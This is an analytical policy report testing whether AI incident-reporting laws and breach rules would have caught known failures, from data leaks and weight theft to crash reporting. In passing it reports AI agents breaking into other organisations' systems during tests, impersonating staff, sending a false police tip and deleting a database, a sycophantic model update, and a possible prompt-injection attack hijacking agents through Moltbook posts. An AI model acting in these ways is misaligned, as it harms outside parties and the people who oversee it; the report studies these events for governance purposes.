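In January 2025, researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, found that anyone on the internet could open a database belonging to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, without a password. It contained more than a million lines of logs, including users' chats and secret keys for DeepSeek's systems. Wiz told DeepSeek, which closed the database within an hour. Wiz then published its findings. Its chief technology officer told Reuters that the database had been so easy to find that others had probably found it too.

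DeepSeek's V3 model was trained with too little computing to reach the EU or California thresholds. A common estimate of training compute is six operations times the number of parameters active at each step times the number of word fragments in the training data. DeepSeek's published figures for V3 give 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which is a third of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk and about 3% of California's minimum.

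The leak was "caught" under the GDPR, assuming the logs included Europeans' chats. DeepSeek could have avoided reporting only by showing that the leak was unlikely to put anyone at risk, which would have been difficult because strangers could read private conversations. DeepSeek might still not have reported the leak, because it told the Garante that same month that EU law did not apply to it. The result under state breach laws is "arguable" because it depends on what users had typed into their chats.

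Wiz found a similar security flaw a year later in Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Moltbook's founder had said that he left all of the coding to AI. Researchers got into its database in under three minutes and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens, according to Gomez and colleagues. Each token worked like a password for an agent's account. Moltbook fixed the problem within hours of hearing from Wiz.

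SB 53 and Article 55 don't cover Moltbook because it ran a website and did not develop a large model. The GDPR would cover the email addresses of any European users. California's breach law covers an email address combined with a password, so the answer there depends on whether an agent's access token counts as a password.

The leak could have done far more damage than these privacy rules measure. Outsiders could change the database as well as read it, and many of the agents that read Moltbook's posts also had access to their owners' files and accounts. An attacker could have inserted instructions into the posts to try to make thousands of agents act against their owners at once. Gomez and colleagues rate the actual harm at 2 to 3 on a five-point scale but the potential harm at 4 to 5. Their framework classifies the case as an "alert" because it was a strong near miss.

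### Private conversations in search results

In July 2025, Fast Company reported that people could find nearly 4,500 ChatGPT conversations through Google, some about users' mental health and relationships. The users had created links to share their chats and ticked a box that made the chats discoverable, though many probably did not realise what this meant. OpenAI removed the option within about a day of the report.

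Three weeks later, Forbes found that search engines had indexed more than 370,000 conversations with xAI's chatbot Grok. Grok's share button had created a public page for each conversation without warning users that the page would appear in search results.

It is "arguable" whether either case was a data breach under the GDPR. The law defines a breach as a security failure that leads to, for example, unauthorised disclosure, but both websites worked as their designers intended. OpenAI has the stronger defence, since its users ticked a box. A different part of the GDPR fits Grok's case better. It requires companies to set up their products so that personal data does not become public by default, but breaking that requirement does not create a duty to report.

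American breach laws probably don't apply, because nobody broke in and users had shared the pages themselves. The AI rules don't apply either, because the models played no part in publishing the conversations.

### When someone steals the weights

A leaked conversation can embarrass or endanger the person who wrote it, while stolen weights can endanger even people who have never used the model. A thief can run the model on private computers, without an account or any monitoring, and retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests.

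The best-known leak of weights involved LLaMA, a group of models that Meta gave to approved researchers in February 2023. About a week later, someone posted the weights on the message board 4chan, where anyone could download them. The calculation used for DeepSeek puts the largest LLaMA model's training at about 5.5 × 10^23 operations, far below the thresholds in both SB 53 and the EU's rule. The SEC's rule probably would not have required disclosure either, since Meta had been giving the models away and the leak was unlikely to matter much to investors.

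The European and Californian rules differ sharply for models large enough to be covered. The EU's Code treats the theft itself as a serious cybersecurity breach and gives the developer five days to report it. According to act legal, the first report should describe what happened, which model was involved and how the company is responding. The company can say what it doesn't yet know, so it can report a theft before finding out who did it or what the thief wants.

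SB 53 requires a report only if the theft leads to death or bodily injury, so the theft rates as "below severity" on the day it happens. Gomez and colleagues criticise this requirement but describe it as "death, bodily injury, or property damage". Property damage counts only in the whistleblower section's version of the clause, so the gap in the reporting duty is wider than they suggest.

The developer may never learn that the condition has been met. Its security team might notice a large file leaving the company's network, but it cannot see what happens on the thief's computers. Suppose the thief uses the model to write malicious software that shuts down a hospital, and a patient dies. The hospital can examine the software, but the code won't necessarily show which model wrote it. Police might find the weights if they seize the thief's computer, but they might not recognise them without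 the developer's help. If they never ask for that help, the developer won't know that the theft led to an injury and will have nothing to report.

The developer has a better chance of catching a thief who sells access to the model, because it can compare that model's answers with those of its own. A criminal group or foreign intelligence service that keeps the model to itself would be much harder to catch this way.

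Gomez and colleagues therefore put theft of weights on their short list of triggers for immediate escalation. Early reporting could help other developers close the same security hole and help investigators know what to look for, though it would not recover the stolen weights.

A rule covering every unauthorised access to weights, like the July 2025 draft of SB 53, could require a company to report that an employee opened the wrong folder. The Code avoids this by requiring reports only of "serious" breaches, although companies may disagree about which breaches are serious. California's injury requirement also excludes trivial cases, but it doesn't cover a theft by a hostile government until someone is injured.

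Of the older laws, the SEC's rule is the most useful for stolen weights. If a public company lost a model that had cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, it would probably have to disclose the theft to investors. The US Attorney General can delay the disclosure for national security reasons. The GDPR applies only if the weights contain personal data, and whether they do is arguable. European data-protection authorities said in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, because someone may be able to extract the data from it.

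### What a breach notice leaves out

A GDPR notice must describe the breach, its likely consequences and the company's response, with approximate numbers of people and records affected where possible. It doesn't have to cover how a model behaved, whereas the EU's Code eventually requires a description of the model outputs that led to an incident, the inputs that produced them and any safeguards that failed.

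Leaving out the model's behaviour made little difference for the ChatGPT bug, because the fault revealed nothing about the model. It matters more for the indexed Grok conversations, in which Forbes found that Grok had given users instructions for making drugs and a bomb, as well as a plan for assassinating Elon Musk. An AI regulator would want to know why Grok had answered those requests, whereas a privacy regulator would want to know how many people's conversations had become public. A breach notice would not have to mention the requests.

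The notices also go to different recipients. Companies must notify data-protection authorities under the GDPR, the people affected and sometimes a state regulator under state laws, and investors under the SEC's rule. None of these rules requires a company to inform the EU's AI Office or California's Office of Emergency Services. In 2023, OpenAI expected one privacy authority to pass its report on to others, but the Garante opened its case because of news reports. An AI regulator has even less reason to expect a privacy authority to forward a notice.

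### Verdicts

| Case | California, SB 53 (New York and Illinois nearly identical) | EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | GDPR | US breach laws and securities rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT bug | Outside scope: no listed event | Outside scope: the model played no part | Caught | Outside scope: no full card numbers, and not a public company |
| Break-in at OpenAI's forum | Outside scope: no access to weights | Arguable: whether the breach was "serious" | Below severity: little risk to individuals | Outside scope: no listed personal information, and not a public company |
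| DeepSeek's database | Outside scope: model too small | Outside scope: model too small | Caught, if Europeans' chats were in the logs | Arguable: what users had typed |
| Conversations in search results | Outside scope: no listed event | Outside scope: the model played no part | Arguable: whether security had failed | Outside scope: users had shared the pages |
| Moltbook's database | Outside scope: not a frontier developer | Outside scope: not a provider of a large model | Caught, if it had European users | Arguable: whether a token is a password |
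| LLaMA leak | Outside scope: model too small | Outside scope: model too small | Arguable: whether weights contain personal data | Below severity: probably not material to investors |
| Theft of a frontier model's weights | Below severity until it causes death or bodily injury | Caught: serious cybersecurity breach. Arguable without the Code | Arguable: whether weights contain personal data | Arguable: whether the theft is material. Outside scope for a private company |

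## How does voluntary reporting distort the record of past failures?

Most of the failures in the earlier sections became public because a victim complained, a journalist investigated or a company chose to publish an account. A researcher can apply a rule's wording correctly to these cases and still get a misleading result, because the failures that never became public may be of a different kind. How misleading the result is depends on how failures become public.

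### Where the lists come from

Researchers who want more cases than the famous ones usually turn to one of four public collections.

The AI Incident Database takes submissions from the public, which its editors check and sort into incidents. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. If so, it isn't an AI incident. Several news reports can belong to one incident. According to *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), the database held 2,813 reports about 547 incidents in September 2023. By mid-November 2026, the highest incident number on the database's home page was 1828, though the true count may be slightly lower because editors retire numbers when they merge duplicates.

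The OECD's monitor is mostly automatic. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. One language model discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents and hazards as the OECD defines them.

The AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) repository began in 2019 as a private project on reputational risk. Its editors assess media reports for relevance, impact, credibility and volume. The MIT AI Incident Tracker, by contrast, adds no cases of its own. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* describes a language model that labels entries from the AI Incident Database by cause, harm and severity.

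| Collection | How entries get in | What counts | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Public submissions, which editors review | Alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system played an important part | Incident numbers up to 1828 in November 2026 |
| OECD monitor | Software selects events from the news | Actual or plausible harm | About 18,935 incidents and hazards in November 2026 |
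| AIAAIC repository | Editors select and assess media reports | A sudden event that "becomes public" and causes or could cause harm | More than 1,100 entries in July 2023 |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | A language model labels entries from the AI Incident Database | As in the AI Incident Database | 1,600 incidents |

Under AIAAIC's definition, which Sidhu and colleagues quote, a failure counts as an incident only if it "becomes public". If a company keeps a failure secret, it is missing from the list and doesn't count as an incident at all.

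The AI Incident Database omits most failures that a built-in safeguard stopped, because its editors count near harm only when something outside the system prevented the damage. If a robot starts moving dangerously, the event counts if a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down. The database therefore can't show how many of these failures a wider threshold would bring in.

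The total in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is about ten times as large as the AI Incident Database's, but it includes entries that aren't failures. Entries for 9 and 10 November 2026 include a forecast of job losses in Germany over 15 years, Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese components, and Norway's limits on new data centres. No company could report any of these as a failure. A back-test on the whole monitor would therefore produce a long list of "outside scope" verdicts that would not show whether the threshold is well drawn.

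The OECD's monitor adds articles to an event for up to four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become a separate event. But the facts that decide a verdict, such as what the company knew and when, often emerge months later in a lawsuit or investigation. The original entry may lack those facts, and the monitor may count the same failure twice.

Machine labelling adds further errors to the record. Until November 2024 the OECD used an older classifier that scored 76% on the severity of harm and only 57% on its type, according to OECD's *Event Registry data*. The OECD is now relabelling the old entries with its newer method. In a pilot check, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compared the tracker's machine labels with those of human reviewers on 10 incidents. If someone sorts thousands of cases by these labels to see which would meet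 a harm threshold, the result will depend partly on how accurate the labels are.

### What gets into the news

Mengesha and colleagues describe entry into a database as a funnel. For example, someone has to recognise the harm as an AI failure, and the information has to reach a person who will report it. The biases at each stage multiply, so if a type of failure has an even chance of passing each of three stages, only one in eight such failures will enter the database.

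A shocking reply from an American chatbot easily enters the record, because users post screenshots and the company issues a statement. At the other extreme, Mengesha and colleagues imagine a credit-scoring model that penalises residents of certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. Nobody can afford to sue, no journalist notices, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having named the problem. The credit-scoring case could be reportable under the EU's rules for high-risk systems, though the chatbot's reply probably wouldn't be.

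The people who run the databases describe similar problems in their own collections. Atherton and McGregor expect wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting to be over-represented, and they caution that a lack of records doesn't mean a country or industry has had no incidents. The OECD acknowledges that its monitor probably holds only a subset of the world's AI incidents and hazards.

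Slow harms are especially likely to be missing from the record, because dependence on a chatbot or gradual persuasion seldom produces an event that anyone reports. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children, drawn from the AI Incident Database, the OECD and AIAAIC, and its counts of these harms are probably too low. Every case reached the databases through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, and none contained a child's own account.

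Technical failures are also underreported. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which looks for cases of AI systems pursuing hidden aims, argues that news coverage favours novel and emotional stories about people, and so misses niche technical incidents in which nobody dies. Failures before release are even rarer in the record. Only 2% of the incidents in the AI Incident Database happened before deployment, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's labels. A back-test that sampled the database at random would therefore contain hardly any failures like those at OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026, which are the hardest test of SB 53's wording.

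Lawsuits make failures visible too. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 incidents that editors added between May and July 2026. Nineteen were errors in formal records, many of them invented citations in court filings. Opposing lawyers have a strong reason to check citations, and judges publish their decisions. If the same chatbot invents a source for an internal memo, probably nobody outside the firm will know.

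Editors' choices also affect which incidents are recorded. At least 15 of the 148 incidents concern manipulated media in Kosovo, because Atherton noticed reports about an election there and then searched back through the local press. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. His search also shows that local reporting contains many failures that international coverage misses, and that one determined person can find them.

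All this makes trends hard to interpret. Booth (2026) reported in Time that incidents in the AI Incident Database rose 50% year over year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the 2024 total. This could be because AI failed more often, more people used it, or journalists paid more attention. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, suggests that the extra attention is outweighed by individual failures ceasing to be news as AI becomes routine. News coverage can also rise while accidents become rarer. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) cites a finding that this happened in aviation between 1996 and 2017, when news attention per fatal air accident rose and such accidents became less frequent.

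The AI Incident Database also draws on sources other than news. Of the five incidents on its home page in mid-November 2026, only one was sourced from a news story, and none from a company that had built the AI. The other four came from notices by a Japanese city whose self-driving bus had hit a wall, a medical college that had found an unauthorised use of patient data, a Slovenian medical association, and Epoch AI, a research group with a website that AI agents had tried to break into.

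### Companies that look for failures find more

Outsiders revealed several of the most serious incidents of 2026. Hugging Face detected the intrusion by OpenAI's agents before OpenAI knew its own tests had caused it, and Reuters linked OpenAI to the hijacked German website. Epoch AI reported that in late October, agents in safety tests run by another firm, Trajectory Labs, tried exploits on Epoch's website and impersonated Epoch's staff. Epoch didn't name the models because it hadn't verified which ones Trajectory had used, so developers couldn't tell from the report whether their own models were involved.

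Companies' records also contained evidence of other failures. After OpenAI's disclosure, developers found similar incidents that, Matias and Zhang point out, nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. Anthropic, for example, found its three intrusions in old test logs. A list of testing failures compiled in mid-July 2026 would have omitted them, although the evidence already existed.

That search made Anthropic look worse than a company that had never searched its logs. Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer from earlier sections, has 30 failures in a year, checks nearly all its logs, and finds and publishes 24. A rival has 60 failures, checks a tenth of its logs, and publishes the 6 it finds. The public record makes Larkfield look four times as dangerous as its rival, even though it had half as many failures. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* identifies this bias in the figures that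 OpenAI and Anthropic publish, which depend partly on how much each company spends on detection.

Atherton and McGregor advise against treating incident counts as safety rates without a good measure of exposure, such as the number of users. A large company with many products will collect more entries than a small one even if each product is safer. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, found that OpenAI was linked to more of them than any company registered with the American securities regulator except Alphabet, Google's parent. OpenAI's count is high at least partly because its products are popular.

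Publishing a failure also gives lawyers evidence, worries customers and may attract a regulator. Staying silent carries little risk if nobody else knows. Companies are therefore likely to disclose most readily when a victim or journalist is about to do it for them, so even their voluntary disclosures would tend to cover the same kinds of failures as the news. Google's account of its training accident is one exception, because no outsider could have discovered the accident.

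Some companies may not hear about failures at all. Wei and Heim found that not every developer gives users a way to report harm, and that existing forms don't always ask what harm occurred. They also note that regulators can have a reason not to ask for reports if a long list of accidents would make them look bad.

Confidentiality makes reporting failures less embarrassing for companies. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the American government, has a site where companies can confidentially report attacks on their AI systems, according to *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*. Companies can learn from one another's reports, but outsiders can't use them to check which past failures a law would have captured.

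### What hidden failures do to a capture rate

A threshold's capture rate is the share of failures it would have required companies to report. Suppose 200 failures happen in a year, only 40 become public, and a threshold captures 20 of the public failures but only 8 of the other 160.

| | Failures | Caught | Capture rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| Hidden | 160 | 8 | 5% |
| All | 200 | 28 | 14% |

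If 20% of failures are public, and a threshold catches 50% of those but only 5% of the rest, it catches 14% of all failures (0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 5%). A back-test on the public cases alone would put the rate at 50%.

The measured rate is wrong because severe harm makes a failure both newsworthy and reportable. A death usually makes the news and meets the threshold, while an agent that a technician stops in time usually does neither. If the threshold caught the same share of hidden failures as of public ones, the measured rate would be correct however many stayed hidden.

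The uncertainty is also wider than the table suggests. Nobody knows the total number of failures, but even a researcher who knew it was 200, and knew nothing about the 160 hidden ones, could say only that the true capture rate was between 10% (if the threshold caught none of the hidden failures) and 90% (if it caught them all).

Comparing two databases doesn't reveal how many failures never became public. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then counting the marked fish in a second. If one database held 30 failures, another held 20, and 15 were in both, the same method would give 30 × 20 ÷ 15 = 40 failures in total. But both databases contain only failures that journalists can see, so the estimate covers only public failures. If another 160 never became public, the method would miss them. Using MIT's tracker as the second database would be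 worse, since all its incidents come from the first.

The bias can also run the other way. Companies have the strongest reasons to hide serious failures, and governments may hide some too. Mengesha and colleagues mention terrorism-related incidents that authorities suppress for national security. OpenAI kept the 2023 theft of its design details from the public for over a year. If such cases are common, a rule that covers security breaches could catch a larger share of hidden failures than of public ones.

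The mix of public cases has the same effect. Of the 148 incidents in Atherton's roundup, 52 were scams or attempts at political influence, often by unidentified people using unnamed tools. Only 11 concerned agents, cybersecurity and related misuse. The American laws on frontier models were not meant to cover most deepfake scams, so testing those laws on the whole database would make them look weaker than they are. For example, if a threshold caught 4 of the 40 public failures and 40 of the 160 hidden ones, the measured capture rate would be 10%, while the true rate would be 22%.

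The likely direction of the bias therefore depends on the rule. For the clauses of SB 53 that require an injury, well-known cases probably exaggerate the capture rate, because injuries attract coverage. For the EU's Code of Practice, which requires reports of serious cybersecurity breaches even when nobody is hurt, well-known cases may understate the capture rate. Either way, famous cases are not a sound basis for estimating what percentage of all AI failures a rule would capture. They are better for showing which words in a rule decide whether a failure must be reported, which doesn't depend on how common each kind of failure is.

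### What car crashes show about compulsory reports

Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, which drive the car themselves, and driver-assistance systems, which need a human to supervise them. Its original order covered even minor crashes of self-driving cars.

In the first results, through mid-May 2022, companies reported 130 crashes involving automated driving systems, and 108 of them injured nobody. If the order had required an injury, it would have captured at most 22 of the 130, or 17%. Nobody could have calculated that percentage from press coverage, because few reporters write about crashes that cause only minor damage, so a news-based list would have missed them. Comparable figures are missing for chatbots and agents.

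Even when reporting was mandatory, companies that could detect more crashes reported more, as with voluntary disclosure. This made their crash counts hard to compare. Over the same period, companies reported 392 crashes involving driver assistance, and Tesla reported 273 of them. Tesla had many such cars on the road, but its cars also send data back automatically, while some other carmakers learned of a crash only if a customer complained. NHTSA warned that these differences affected the numbers.

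An amendment in June 2025 raised the threshold for reporting crashes. Companies no longer had to report a minor crash of a self-driving car if it caused less than $1,000 in property damage. For driver-assistance systems, towing alone no longer made a crash reportable, but an injury that required hospital treatment or an airbag deployment still did. The deadline for reporting serious crashes went from one day to five.

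These changes would reduce the number of reports even if every car crashed exactly as often as before, so any trend in reports that spans June 2025 partly reflects the rule change. The new threshold is also harder to evaluate, because NHTSA no longer receives reports of the crashes it leaves out. Testing it requires the older data, from when companies reported more.

### Cruise's incomplete report

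On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

The crash was plainly reportable, and Cruise reported it to NHTSA. But its first reports left out the dragging, which Cruise staff already knew about. The omission made the crash look like an accident that another driver had caused and the robotaxi could hardly have avoided. It also hid the fact that the car's software could not detect that a person was trapped underneath.

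California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to a $500,000 fine.

A back-test would correctly count this crash as caught, but the regulator did not get the most important fact from the report. The report could be checked because there was video, a badly injured victim and a second authority asking questions. A developer's account of what its model did inside its own systems would be much harder to check, since the developer usually has the only logs.

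The episode also suggests that official reports would give researchers an imperfect set of test cases. The reports would include many failures that never reach the news, but the facts would still come from companies with an interest in how those failures are judged.

### Confidential reports in aviation

Aviation's confidential reporting system, which NASA runs for the aviation regulator, deals with the fear of punishment more directly. Wei and Heim call it the gold standard for voluntary reporting. NASA guarantees reporters anonymity and can offer them some protection from liability, so pilots describe mistakes that caused no damage and that nobody else would have noticed. According to Sidhu and colleagues, no widely adopted system collects such near misses for AI.

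Even so, nobody can use the NASA reports to calculate how often a mistake happens. NASA treats the number of reports about a problem as a minimum, because people choose whether to report. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* cites research on American commercial aviation that found past accidents helped predict the number of later voluntary reports. More reports may mean that a recent crash has made pilots more alert, much as OpenAI's disclosure prompted other developers to check their logs.

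Trust also varies from place to place. In interviews that the same work cites, pilots in Greece gave fear of blame, stigma and career damage as reasons not to report. A confidential channel works only if people trust that it is confidential, and American aviation has had about fifty years to build that trust.

Compulsory investigation has gaps too. Of 269 commercial air accidents between 2018 and 2023, only 57% had a published final report, partly because some countries lack the capacity to investigate. Plane crashes are much easier to notice than AI failures, and the rules for investigating them are decades old, so AI reporting is unlikely to do better in its first few years.

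### Official AI reports so far

Few governments have a working system for reporting AI incidents. By November 2025, California and South Korea had joined China and the European Union on Wei and Heim's list of jurisdictions with reporting duties specific to general-purpose AI. China's rule requires companies to report "illegal content" rather than safety failures. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30%, or at most seven, had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. According to a machine-written entry in the OECD's monitor, Australia's prime minister announced a regulator with powers to demand rapid incident reports after an OpenAI agent breached a health department website in June 2026.

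None of these reporting duties has yet produced a public set of cases. OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office of the attack on Hugging Face, but the AI Office does not appear to have published a count of the reports it receives. California's Office of Emergency Services did not give legislators a count when they asked for one in August. The duties in New York and Illinois do not start until 2027.

California's first annual summary, due on 1 January 2027, will cover critical safety incidents that the Office has reviewed. *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's register of agency reports, lists due dates up to 2038 and no report filed so far.

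SB 53 requires the information to be anonymous and aggregated, and the Office must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Readers therefore probably won't learn which company or model was involved, or enough about an incident to match it with a case in a public database. The law also doesn't require the Office to show how a developer interpreted "loss of control" or "materially increased catastrophic risk", and several verdicts depend on those phrases. If there are only one or two reports in a year, the Office may have to be even vaguer, because almost any detail could identify the company.

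The summary also can't include failures that developers decided were not reportable. A total of zero could mean that no critical safety incident happened, that developers missed some, or that they read the definition narrowly. To tell these apart, someone would have to review the cases that developers ruled out, but SB 53 doesn't require developers to send those to the state.

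## Which changes of wording would have caught more, and at what cost?

Developers do not have to show California the cases they rule out, so anyone testing a different wording has to use failures that are already public. Gomez and colleagues did this with their own framework, sorting ten incidents into five to escalate, two to treat as alerts and three to discard. Their stress test is still the best published evidence on where thresholds miss cases.

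### How the stress test worked

An assessor takes the framework's eight criteria in order:

1. Was AI a cause of the incident?
2. Does an exclusion apply, such as one for military systems?
3. Did the incident involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, the copying-out of a model's weights, or a developer's loss of control?
4. Does it share a root cause with other recent incidents? If so, the assessor treats them all as one cluster.
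5. Has a recognised kind of harm occurred, and is it at least "severe", the fourth of five levels?
6. Does containing it require several countries to cooperate?
7. Has permanent damage in one country had effects in others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness other systems share?

An incident that meets the third criterion goes straight to "escalate". Other incidents usually get there only if they have caused severe harm that has spread across borders. A near miss that reveals a shared weakness becomes an "alert".

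From their results, Gomez and colleagues identified four reasons existing rules miss incidents. Some rules apply only after harm is confirmed, even when the danger is clear earlier, as with stolen weights. Some assess each incident separately, so a flood of fake images is treated as many small wrongs. Some use legal tests that nobody can apply to a developer's data, such as whether a model has infringed fundamental-rights obligations. Nearly all are designed for events with a beginning and an end, which leaves out ongoing conditions.

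Better triggers would not fix all of this, because a trigger depends on agreed definitions, and those definitions depend on data that someone holds. For example, a threshold for emotional dependence on a chatbot cannot work until people agree on how to score that dependence.

The test is limited because it uses only ten incidents, and the researchers picked them to cover particular kinds of risk. Two of the five escalated cases, the Russian influence campaign and the poisoning of chatbots' training data, also overlap because both include incident 968 in the AI Incident Database.

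The results also depended heavily on judgement. Escalation required a score of level 4, but neither Grok's sexualised images nor the psychological harm to chatbot users scored above level 3 in any category of harm. The assessors still escalated both because they considered each cluster severe as a whole. A stricter assessor using the same criteria would have escalated three incidents instead of five. The Claude Code espionage campaign met the third criterion, but it doesn't clearly match any of the listed triggers. The nearest is loss of control, but Anthropic was able to close the attackers' accounts.

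The framework was also designed to decide when countries should respond together, which requires a higher bar than deciding when a company should tell its own regulator. Gomez and colleagues did not run the ten incidents through SB 53 or the AI Act clause by clause. Because none of the ten was a routine fault, the test can show what a threshold misses but gives little evidence of what it would catch needlessly.

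### Training, testing and internal use

Removing one condition from a threshold would have captured a missed failure only if that failure met all the other conditions, so some popular proposals would have caught fewer additional failures than they seem to.

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published by the AI governance think tank GovAI on 18 September 2026, recommends that reporting duties include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. SB 53 already covers those stages, except that its deception clause exempts tests designed to provoke deception. Adding the words "including during training, evaluation and internal use" would therefore not change any of the verdicts on the testing cases. Deleting the exception would not settle the case of the attack on Hugging Face, because "materially increased catastrophic risk" would still be in dispute.

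The three intrusions by Anthropic's models were not reportable in California because they injured nobody. A clause covering any unauthorised access by a model to another organisation's systems would have captured the Hugging Face attack and the intrusions by Anthropic's frontier models. It would have left out the visa applications, since filling in a public form isn't unauthorised access. Lowering the harm requirement provides most of the benefit, while naming the stages of development mainly prevents arguments about whether a test counts.

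Changing the definition doesn't help if the developer doesn't notice the event. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police during testing in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. SB 53's deadline runs from discovery, so even if the event had been reportable, Anthropic could have reported it more than two months after the tip and still met the deadline.

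### Near misses

The first of GovAI's seven recommendations concerns near misses, and Gomez and colleagues found no binding AI framework that requires companies to report them. A clause on near misses has to specify which harm the event nearly caused.

SB 53's loss-of-control clause could catch more if it covered an event that "causes or could have caused" death or bodily injury. The altered medicine doses at Larkfield's invented hospital would move from "below severity" to "arguable", because only "loss of control" would still be in dispute. The GPT-4o update would also become arguable on the day of the rollback, because a model that encourages people to stop taking medication could injure someone. The attack on Hugging Face would probably still fall outside the clause, because hundreds of agents broke into a company's servers but nobody came close to physical injury. Replit's deleted database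 would fall outside it for the same reason.

The same near-miss wording would catch more in Europe, because the AI Act's list of harms includes serious harm to health and property, and the Act has no loss-of-control condition. That wording would probably capture the GPT-4o update, if the model was large enough, and would give regulators a reasonable case that Replit's deletion was reportable, because the deletion could have been permanent.

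Federal guidance from October 2026, according to Hoefer, defines a near miss as an event that created a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of an incident. "Reasonably foreseeable" covers more than "imminent". If a contractor leaves a test environment connected to the internet and an engineer notices before any model uses the connection, an incident was foreseeable but perhaps not imminent. A rule that used only "imminent" would probably miss this case, even though the same mistake led to Anthropic's intrusions.

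Broader wording would also produce many more reports. If AI failures resemble the hospital incidents that Wei and Heim cite, most of these reports would describe events that caused no harm, and they could easily overwhelm a small agency.

### Events that are reportable without harm

The World Health Organization avoids much of this problem by naming a few events that countries must always report. Under its International Health Regulations, a single case of smallpox, SARS, polio from a wild virus or a new type of human influenza requires notification, even if the patient recovers. Countries must report other outbreaks if officials judge that at least two of four conditions are met: the impact is serious, the event is unusual, it could spread internationally, and it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade.

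A similar list for AI would make the biggest difference for thefts of model weights, because the developer would have to report a theft as soon as it discovers one instead of waiting for an injury it may never hear about. California could require this by restoring the weights clause from the July 2025 draft of SB 53.

Different wording could also cover attempts to get help with weapons. The preamble to the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) refers to several apparent attempts to use AI products to create biological weapons. SB 53's catastrophe clause applies only once harm has occurred, so a developer that sees such an attempt in its logs has no duty under that clause to tell the state.

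An always-report list works only if people can recognise what is on it, and some AI incidents are harder to recognise than diseases. A laboratory can confirm smallpox. Theft of weights is fairly close to that, because a file either left the company's network or it didn't. But there is no test for "loss of control", and OpenAI, Anthropic and their critics disagree about which of the summer's events qualified. "Help with a weapon" is also vague, since chemistry students and terrorists can ask some of the same questions.

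### A number that catches too much

Gomez and colleagues point to the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers banks and other financial firms, as a middle way between vague legal tests and SB 53's very high thresholds. DORA's thresholds for computer failures include more than 100,000 affected clients or 10% of users (either number meets the same threshold), a duration of more than 24 hours, effects in at least two EU countries, and a cost of more than 100,000 euros. A failure that affects a critical service is generally "major", and therefore reportable, if it meets at least two thresholds.

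Two cases can illustrate how these changes of wording would apply. One is the GPT-4o update, which went out to a service with 500 million weekly users. The other is a hypothetical fault in the same service, in which an update to the phone app logs out one user in a thousand for half an hour.

| Threshold | GPT-4o update | Login fault |
|---|---|---|
| Over 100,000 clients | Met: up to 500 million | Met: 500,000 |
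| Over 10% of users | Met, if exposure counts | Not met: 0.1% |
| Over 24 hours | Met: several days | Not met: 30 minutes |
| Two or more EU countries | Met | Met |
| Over 100,000 euros | Unknown | Probably not met |

The threshold of 100,000 clients catches both. In a service of this size, that is one user in 5,000, so almost any fault worth fixing would affect more people than that. Requiring a second threshold would exclude few of these faults, because a global service nearly always has users in two countries. The login fault would therefore count as major under DORA's method, assuming that ChatGPT counted as a critical service.

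Keeping only the 10% test would exclude the login fault and still catch the flattery. But it would also catch a complete outage that lasted five minutes, and it would miss harm concentrated in a small group. If an update harmed only the 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users who show signs of suicidal planning, the share harmed would be far below 10%. Gomez and colleagues suggest adjusting severity for vulnerable people, which would be better here than a larger number.

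DORA's thresholds suit banks because a failure in a bank's systems mostly harms clients in the same way, by stopping them from paying or getting at their money. But a chatbot can do harm even when its software works perfectly. The World Health Organization's questions better separate that kind of harm from a software fault. A model that starts praising users' delusions is unusual and crosses borders, so it gets two positive answers, while the login fault only crosses borders. The drawback is that somebody has to decide what counts as unusual, and the company would do so first.

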